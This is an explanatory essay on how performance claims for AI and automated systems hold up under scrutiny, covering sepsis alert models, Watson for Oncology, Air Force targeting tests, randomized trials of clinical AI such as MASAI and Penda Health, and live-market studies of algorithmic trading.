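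The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

The way researchers count can change the score more than the choice of model does. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. But patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alarm, because they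 typically stayed less than five hours, while those with sepsis stayed nearly seven days.

When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after one goes off. With an eight-hour silence, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

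Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic ships, without retraining it on local records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained theirs and ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing its scores to staff. Its AUROC was 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours. It was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 when judged by visit, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

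Some models stay accurate when they are used at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system at another hospital group's emergency departments and measured scores of 0.906 to 0.960. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a vendor's score is inflated without testing the model on its own patients.

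### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and IBM promoted it with concordance rates, meaning how often its recommendations matched those of a hospital's doctors. IBM reported rates of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer at a hospital in Bangalore. The overall rate at a hospital in Bangkok was 83%. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with a team of cancer specialists on 656 colon cancer patients in Incheon, South Korea, and found a rate of 48.9%.

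The 96% and 48.9% figures are for different cancers, so comparing them would be misleading. The Bangalore result for colon cancer, 81%, is a better comparison for the 48.9%. The definition of agreement also matters. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the 48.9% includes only matches with the first group. Lee and colleagues' wider measure of acceptable agreement gave 65.8%. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, another Korean study, reports that the rate rose to 88.4% when treatments marked "for consideration" were also counted. Someone who chose among these definitions after seeing the data could report almost any figure from about half to nearly 90%.

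Local conditions explain some of the disagreement. Watson's preferred treatments came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, while Korean doctors worked with different guidelines, insurance rules and patients. In the Incheon study, agreement was only about 20% for patients aged 70 and over. Korea Biomedical Review reports that another Korean hospital found more than 90% agreement overall but only 50% among 12 stomach cancer patients, and blamed Watson's Western training data.

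Concordance is also a poor measure of benefit. If Watson had always agreed with the doctors, it would have changed no treatment and helped no patient, except perhaps by saving time. It could improve treatment only where it disagreed with the doctors and was right, and a study that treats the doctors' choice as the correct answer counts all of those cases as errors.

### The Air Force targeting test

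In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident in its answers. He blamed the training data.

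The 90% figure in this test was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, though headlines can give the impression that its accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Recognition programs usually produce such an estimate with each answer, and a program is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Simpson's figures were rough, spoken remarks about one experimental program, so they don't show how common such overconfidence is.

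A natural way for an armed force to increase autonomy is to let the system act alone when its confidence is above some threshold and send the doubtful cases to a person. Poor calibration would have made this rule fail in Simpson's test, because the program gave its wrong answers high confidence scores. An officer relying on those scores would have expected about 10 errors in 100 identifications and got about 75.

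Military Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Current models may do better, but the drop in poor conditions is a reason to ask for results by weather and visibility as well as an average.

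In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools produced more plans of attack than human planners, and did so faster, but some of the plans were unworkable. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors were subtle. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Experts have to check for such mistakes, and the time this takes reduces the benefit of faster planning.

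### When a test on past data is enough

Dimitris Melas, then head of research at the index company MSCI, joked that he had never seen a bad back-test, according to Quantopian's *9 Mistakes Quants Make That Cause Backtests to Lie*. People seldom show bad back-tests, though these are the most informative. *Backtesting and Validation*, a textbook chapter, calls back-tests "a filter, not an oracle". Tuning, leakage and easy conditions mostly raise scores, so a system that does badly despite these advantages will probably do worse in use.

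A poor result on stored data justifies stopping a project if the system does worse than its comparator, the sample is large enough to rule out bad luck, and the test conditions were no harder than real ones. Wang's headline rule lost money once the leak was closed, so there is no reason to trade on it. The Air Force result was enough reason not to use that program with the overhead sensor.

The decision should cover only the tested version and use, because performance can change between versions. Epic's second model, for example, was much better than its first. The testers also need to check that the answers they score against are right. Korean doctors' disagreement with Watson showed that Watson fit their hospital poorly, but not that its treatments were worse.

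A good result on past data is never enough to justify more autonomy, because the data record what happened while people were making the decisions. A hospital's records contain the outcomes of patients whom doctors examined and treated, with or without an alert. They don't show what would have happened if the system had ordered the treatment itself. Past share prices do not include the effect of the strategy's own orders, and archived images do not show how an enemy would respond to the weapon.

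Suppose a hospital wants Epic's new model to order antibiotics automatically for every patient it flags. At the University of Michigan, 13 of every 100 flagged patients had sepsis by the study's definition, so 87 would get treatment for a condition they did not have. The stored data are enough to reject that plan. Even if a future model were right about 90 of every 100, the hospital still would not know whether earlier antibiotics saved lives, how many patients the drugs harmed, or whether nurses would watch patients less closely once the system was ordering treatment. It also would not know the marginal benefit of autonomy, which is how much automatic orders add to an alert that a doctor could act on within minutes.

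Even developers who say they can offer only tests on past data, especially for rare events such as a missile attack, can run the system silently on live data, as Dutta and colleagues did. This removes much of the leakage and tests the system under current conditions. If it does well, they have a good case for letting it advise people, and they can then measure how often those people were right to overrule it. To justify removing those people, developers need to compare what happens with and without human approval.

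## Randomized trials of clinical AI

A randomized trial can make the comparison that stored data can't, because its patients actually receive different care. Few AI products in medicine have gone through one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. For three devices, the trial's main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. For 28, it was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate.

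Abulibdeh and colleagues classify four of the 34 studies as retrospective and describe most of the studies as observational, meaning that nobody assigned patients to the device at random. Twenty-five enrolled 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32. The count probably misses some trials. The researchers found them through registration numbers in the FDA's device summaries, so they could have overlooked a trial that a university began after the FDA cleared the product. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, counts only six randomized trials.

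Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are similar to an older product, so the makers never had to measure patients' health. A device that hasn't been tested in a trial may still work well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest trial evidence for AI in breast screening and colonoscopy.

### What randomization adds

When researchers compare patients whose doctors use an AI tool with patients whose doctors don't, the groups usually differ in other ways too. Keen doctors adopt new tools first, and hospitals often introduce a tool along with extra staff or training. Assigning the tool at random makes the groups alike, on average, in age, illness, quality of doctor and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in results then comes from the tool or from chance.

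Researchers have to decide what to randomize. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, software randomized each set of images once the radiographer had taken it. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers randomized the clinicians, because a clinician who had learned something from the AI's advice on one patient would carry it over to the next. Randomizing clinicians makes estimates less precise, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Penda researchers allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients, so their target of 9,000 would provide about as much information as 6,000 patients randomized individually.

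Trials normally use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they used it. Comparing only the people who used the tool with the control group would undo the randomization, because people who choose to use it differ from those who don't. An intention-to-treat analysis measures the benefit of offering the tool, which can be much smaller than the benefit of using it.

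### How a non-inferiority trial sets its margin

Developers often promise that an AI system will match existing care with less work. A non-inferiority trial suits that claim because it tests whether the new method is worse than existing care by more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, a margin they chose by weighing the reading work that AI would save against the number of interval cancers.

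*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

AI-supported screening met the trial's non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better, and the 12% reduction may be due to chance. Taking the control group's rate as given, the interval runs from 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more, and the margin allowed 35 more.

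The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 15%, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see any results. A narrower margin requires a larger trial. MASAI needed 100,000 women for a margin of 20% and would have needed nearly four times as many for a margin of 10%.

A margin should also be smaller than the contribution of the person the trial removes, or a useless replacement could pass. Swedish screening normally uses two radiologists per examination, and Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that the second one finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If removing that radiologist turned all of those into interval cancers, the interval-cancer rate would rise by 25%, which is more than the 20% margin. But some of those cancers would not appear until the next screening or later, so the true rise could be below the margin. The interval-cancer result alone therefore can't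 rule out that the AI contributed nothing. The number of cancers found at screening is better evidence that it did contribute.

### One radiologist instead of two

In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist instead of two read the 92% of examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. A radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

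Lång and colleagues analysed results from the first 80,000 women as a safety check and would have considered stopping the trial if AI-supported screening had found too few cancers. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. Nobody timed the readings, but the researchers estimate that the difference would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work at 50 examinations an hour. That saving does not account for the cost of the AI system.

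The final accuracy results appear below. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports the detection rates, which come from an earlier MASAI analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
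| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. About two-thirds of the rise came from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the lower rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 may be cancers that AI helped find years early, which is the purpose of screening. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those only exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

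The evidence on whether the AI finds dangerous cancers early is mixed. In the safety analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Gommers and colleagues later found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large interval cancers, though these counts were descriptive. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women at later screenings. The trial's listed outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

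Screening programmes that see MASAI's data will be tempted to remove the remaining radiologist from low-risk examinations. In the safety analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. If the AI alone had cleared those women, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings than they did in the AI group. Missing all six cancers would have added at most 0.15 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 9% of the control group's rate.

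That is a projection that MASAI did not test. Radiologists also called back some women because they had reported a symptom such as a lump, and a programme without a radiologist would need another way to identify these women. The closest evidence on AI alone comes from ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists and an AI read the same women's images. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which counted as non-inferior. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. Because radiologists also read the images, the study measured what the AI would have flagged, and no woman had to rely on it alone.

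The benefit also depends on how many radiologists in a country read each examination. South Korea's programme uses one. In AI-STREAM, a non-randomized study there, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. AI could not halve the reading work in Korea, because there was no second radiologist to remove. The review advises against averaging these studies together, since they addressed different questions.

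### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

At Penda's clinics, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

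The headline claim of OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) is that clinicians using the tool made fewer errors. The evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of 39,849 visits that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues projected that each year at Penda the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000.

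Those projections assume about 400,000 visits a year, with one diagnostic error avoided in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without AI and treatment errors in more than half. But in follow-up calls eight days later, 4.3% of the patients seen without AI who answered said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. So most of the errors the panel counted probably made no difference that patients noticed within eight days.

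The panel also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in what they write, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The benefit came partly from how Penda supported the software's use. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as those without it would have. The effect grew after Penda coached its staff, told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues and recognised those who used the tool well.

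### No clear gain for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial, which measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. OpenAI gave Penda technical help and computing credits but had no role in the trial. According to ReachMD, the results came out in June 2026. A radio story covered them for a wider audience in July.

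Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

Treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group than in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. Michigan Public's radio story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which listeners could easily have taken to mean that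 treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group.

The raw and adjusted figures probably differ because the two groups happened to be spread unevenly across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the control group, while Zimmerman had 1,088 and 401. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group saw more patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Penda avoided this problem in the earlier study by randomizing within each clinic.

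The trial was also too small to detect the likely effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. They now estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the radio programme that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

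The second trial confirmed the earlier finding about notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. But the trial found no difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of malnutrition. Both studies randomized clinicians, so their conclusions, fewer errors in one and no clear benefit in the other, differ because of what each measured.

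Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the AI cost about 4 cents. That would be a small net saving, before counting the costs of building and supporting the tool.

Some benefits may not appear within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described on the programme how a yellow alert prompted her to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Finding a defect like this could change a child's life without affecting the count of treatment failures two weeks later. But this is one case, and nobody knows how often the tool leads to such a discovery.

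For the trial, doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the AI's advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28.4% of the time.

These figures suggest that clinicians wasted good advice, but they don't show that the AI should act without a clinician. The trial had no group in which the AI acted alone, and without a clinician, nobody would have stopped the 4.2% of alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate. The AI also worked from notes that a clinician had written after examining the patient.

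### Eye examinations without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Some AI systems diagnose this damage from a photograph without a doctor, so trials of these systems test AI acting alone.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. In one group, staff photographed each participant's eyes at the diabetes clinic, and the AI gave a result on the spot. The other group got a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why they should go. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group.

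The 100% completion rate follows almost automatically from the design, because participants had the exam at a clinic they were already visiting. That convenience is still a benefit, since most people who were given a referral never went.

Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the AI group followed through with a specialist, compared with 22% of the control group. These percentages measure different things. The 64% is 16 of the 25 people the AI had flagged, while the 22% is the same 18 people in the control group who had gone for a first examination.

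A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated that the AI had missed nobody with the disease and had a specificity of 78.9%. These estimates imply that, of the 25 young people the AI flagged, about 10 probably had the disease and needed care, and about 15 were false alarms. The control group's examinations found no disease. The trial did not report whether anyone received treatment or kept their sight, and six months would have been too short to learn much about sight.

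The trial also didn't isolate the marginal benefit of autonomy, because it didn't compare the AI with having the clinic take the same photographs and send them to a human reader elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparison but chose referral because it is the standard of care.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda in which AI screened 827 people with diabetes and 275 met the criteria for a referral. Researchers randomly assigned these 275 people to receive either the AI's result immediately or advice after a person had graded the images. Of those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the others. Everyone had the same screening, so the gain of 12 percentage points probably came from not having to wait for a human grader.

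Attending an appointment is a surrogate outcome for keeping one's sight, and people who attend because of a false alarm gain nothing. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger trial, with 2,364 participants, that addresses part of this problem by counting attendance only among people who truly needed a referral. The trial compares an immediate AI result with a phone call two to four weeks later.

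### Time saved on notes and code

A randomized trial has also tested Microsoft's claim that its note-writing tool DAX Copilot saves five minutes per visit. Lobentanzer describes how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 doctors to DAX, a rival tool called Nabla, or their usual method. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less (interval 9.4% less to 5.9% more), which was not a significant effect. The two intervals overlap too much for the trial to show that Nabla is better than DAX.

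Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those who had one never tried it. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits where doctors used it, Nabla cut note time in those visits by about 30%. In two other studies that Lobentanzer reviews, clinicians spent just over five minutes per patient on notes before they had a tool. A 30% cut would save about a minute and a half, and a five-minute saving would eliminate almost all note-writing. Microsoft may have counted work besides notes, but then it should specify which work in the claim.

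Doctors' estimates of how much time they save are a poor substitute for measurements. In another study that Lobentanzer cites, 86.5% of 252 doctors thought that an AI note-writer had reduced their documentation time, but there was no overall link between what they believed and what the records showed.

Software developers made the same mistake in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers forecast that AI would make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, partly because they spent time checking and fixing the AI's code. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

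People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, all the developers did the same small, self-contained programming task. Those who had the tool finished 55.8% faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at about 35%. METR's developers, by contrast, were working on large projects that they already understood better than the AI did.

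METR measured its 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up experiment pointed towards a speed-up and that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. It considered its estimate of the gain unreliable, because some developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Clinical trials could have the same problem once doctors depend on a tool. If the doctors who benefit most refuse to risk being in the control group, a trial will underestimate the benefit.

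### What the trials leave open

Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that reviewers attributed to AI Consult, but they warn that their trial was too small to rule out rare ones. With no such event among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about one in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, a rate that high would mean serious harm to about 250 patients.

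Trials are also slow compared with software development. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026, for a version of Transpara that was at least four years old. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which was already old when the results came out. A newer version will often be better, but the original trial can't show this. Lång and colleagues planned to keep MASAI's images so that they could run later versions on them and compare the answers with the known outcomes. This would show whether a new version finds more cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

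Results may not carry over to other places. All of MASAI's readings took place at one centre, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Penda is a private urban network that regularly audits its staff and gives them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more in clinics with weaker care. But it might help less if those clinics lack the tests and medicines it recommends.

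Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe, and Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians could lose skills over time. A three-month trial like Penda's is too short to detect either effect.

A trial of AI used with a clinician doesn't measure how the AI performs alone. In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every woman's images, and every patient in the Penda trial saw a clinician who could overrule the AI. If Penda wanted AI Consult to issue prescriptions itself, it would need a new trial that compared the AI's prescriptions with and without a clinician's approval.

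## Automated trading measured in live markets

In share trading, people stopped approving each order long ago. Algorithms choose when to buy and sell, at what price and in what quantity. Firms that trade this way claim that algorithms lower trading costs for everyone else and make prices more accurate by reacting to news faster than a person. Algorithms have traded long enough for researchers to check both claims against records of live markets instead of relying on back-tests.

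Most of these programs do one of two jobs. An execution algorithm carries out a large order for an investor such as a pension fund, splitting it into small pieces to limit the effect on the price. A market-making algorithm offers to buy and sell the same share all day, to profit from the gap between its two prices.

### What a trade costs

A share's bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay for it, and its ask is the lowest price anyone will accept. Researchers treat the midpoint between the two as the best available estimate of what the share is worth.

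Suppose the bid is $49.97 and the ask is $50.03, so the bid-ask spread, the gap between them, is 6 cents and the midpoint is $50.00. An investor buys 1,000 shares and gets them for $50.02, a cent below the advertised price. She has paid 2 cents a share above the midpoint, which is $20 on $50,000 of shares, or 4 basis points. Economists call this cost the effective half-spread:

effective half-spread = (price paid − midpoint) / midpoint

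The full effective spread is twice that, 8 basis points, and measures the cost of buying the shares and later selling them. Effective spreads measure cost better than advertised spreads because they use the prices people paid.

The seller may not keep the whole $20. Suppose the buyer knew something the seller didn't, and five minutes later the midpoint has risen to $50.015. The shares are now worth $15 more than at the time of the trade, so the seller is left with $5. The $15 is the price impact of the trade, and the $5 is the realized spread. Liquidity providers, who post prices for others to trade at, lose money to better-informed traders in this way and widen the spread to cover the loss. An algorithm can cancel an outdated price before someone takes advantage of it, so in theory it loses less and can quote a narrower spread.

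### Automatic quotes on the New York Stock Exchange

Comparing costs over time is a weak test of this theory. Electronic messages, mostly orders and cancellations, rose from about 35 a minute for the average large US share in early 2001 to about 250 a minute by the end of 2005. Spreads narrowed over the same years, but so much else changed that the two trends may be unrelated. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) found that the link reversed after removing the changes common to all shares.

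A 2003 change in procedure at the New York Stock Exchange provided a better test. Until then, the exchange's specialists, who ran trading in each share, published the best bid and ask by hand, and their clerks could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed. Trading algorithms received new prices sooner, and message traffic in the most active fifth of shares rose by about 50%. Specialists kept their other advantages and still executed most trades by hand.

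The exchange switched six large shares to automatic quotes on January 29, 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and all the rest on May 27. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an event outside the researchers' control changed some shares before others. Between those dates, the researchers could compare shares that had automatic quotes with shares that did not yet. Share prices rose during those months for unrelated reasons, but the rise affected both groups.

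The study covered 1,082 shares over eight months and compared each one before and after the switch. It used instrumental variables to count only the extra algorithmic trading that the switch produced. Without this method, the researchers might have picked up the reverse effect, in which algorithms move into shares that are already cheap to trade. The figures here come from the 2008 working paper. Hendershott and colleagues published the study in *The Journal of Finance* in 2011.

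The effective half-spread fell by 0.17 basis points for the largest fifth of shares, 0.21 for the next fifth and 0.23 for the middle fifth. The half-spread on the largest shares averaged about 3.7 basis points, so it fell by about 5%. An investor buying $50,000 of those shares would have saved 85 cents. This saving is small, but it applies to a very large number of trades.

With the stricter instrumental-variables method, the fall in trading costs was statistically significant only in the two largest quintiles of companies by size. Most small companies' shares switched on the last day, which left few comparisons, so it is unclear whether algorithms did nothing for small shares or there was too little data to detect an effect. An exchange that cited the result as a benefit for all shares would be overstating the evidence.

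### Why the result is probably causal

The exchange switched large, active shares first, and people involved said that it otherwise mainly chose shares whose specialists were open to new technology. This non-random order would produce a false result only if trading in those shares was about to become cheaper in the same weeks anyway. The early shares did not differ significantly from the others in anything the researchers measured except size and trading activity.

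If the software had only displayed prices more promptly, without changing the cost of trading, spreads would have looked wider, but Hendershott and colleagues found that they narrowed. Suppose the bid is $50.00, the published ask is $50.06, and a new seller offers shares at $50.04. Under the old system, the published midpoint might still be $50.03, so someone who bought at $50.04 would appear to have paid 1 cent above it. With an up-to-date midpoint of $50.02, the same buyer would appear to have paid 2 cents above it.

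The number of shares on offer at the best prices also fell, which could hurt investors with large orders. The researchers estimated that an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed the quoted spread by 10% would reduce the quantity on offer by about 4%. A large buyer would still save money overall unless she paid a spread more than 240% wider on the last 4% of her order, and she would more likely pay about a cent extra.

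The evidence on price accuracy is less direct. After the switch, the prices of large shares changed more through new quotes and less through trades, which means quotes reflected news before anyone had to trade on it. This suggests better-informed prices, but the study did not compare prices with what the companies later turned out to be worth.

### Who received the gain

Liquidity providers' profits rose, although the researchers had expected algorithms to lower costs by competing those profits away. The table shows the estimated effect, in basis points, of the same increase in algorithmic trading on two groups of shares.

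| | Largest fifth of shares | Second-largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity providers' losses to better-informed traders (price impact) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| What liquidity providers kept (realized spread) | +0.35 | +0.76 |
| Cost to investors (effective half-spread) | −0.18 | −0.32 |

Investors received only about a third of what liquidity providers stopped losing. The specialists' share of trading in large companies fell, so the profit probably went to other firms. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that the first firms with good algorithms faced little competition because rivals needed time to build their own. If so, investors' share may have grown later.

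The study measured the effect of more algorithmic trading in 2003, when people still handled much of the work, so it also can't support every claim about automation today. Later research suggests that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The Modern Markets Initiative's comparison of today's spreads with those of the 1990s therefore gives little idea of what further automation would add.

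### Races between fast traders

An algorithm that can quickly cancel its own outdated quote can also profit from another trader's. Suppose futures on the S&P 500, contracts whose value follows that share index, jump in price in Chicago. For an instant, funds that track the same index are still on sale elsewhere at the old price. Fast traders race to buy them, while the firms that posted the old prices race to cancel. This is called latency arbitrage, and winning requires only speed because everyone sees the same news.

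Ordinary market data can't show these races, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the list of orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They got the records through the UK financial regulator's legal power to demand information. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They identified races from the failed messages and measured what each was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

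The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 22% of trading volume took place in races, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the trade showed a loss one second later.

Liquidity providers widen their spreads to cover what they lose in races, which raises costs for other investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or roughly £50 per £1 million of shares. The average effective spread in their data was just over 3 basis points, and they calculate that eliminating the races would lower investors' costs by 17%. They estimate the sums at stake across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

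Exchanges could end the races by holding frequent batch auctions, in which they collect orders over a short interval and match them all at once. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then gain nothing. The 17% is a projected effect of such a change, and it depends on liquidity providers passing the saving on to investors. Liquidity providers in New York kept about two-thirds of a similar saving in 2003. Budish had also helped develop the case for changing how exchanges match orders before he measured the problem.

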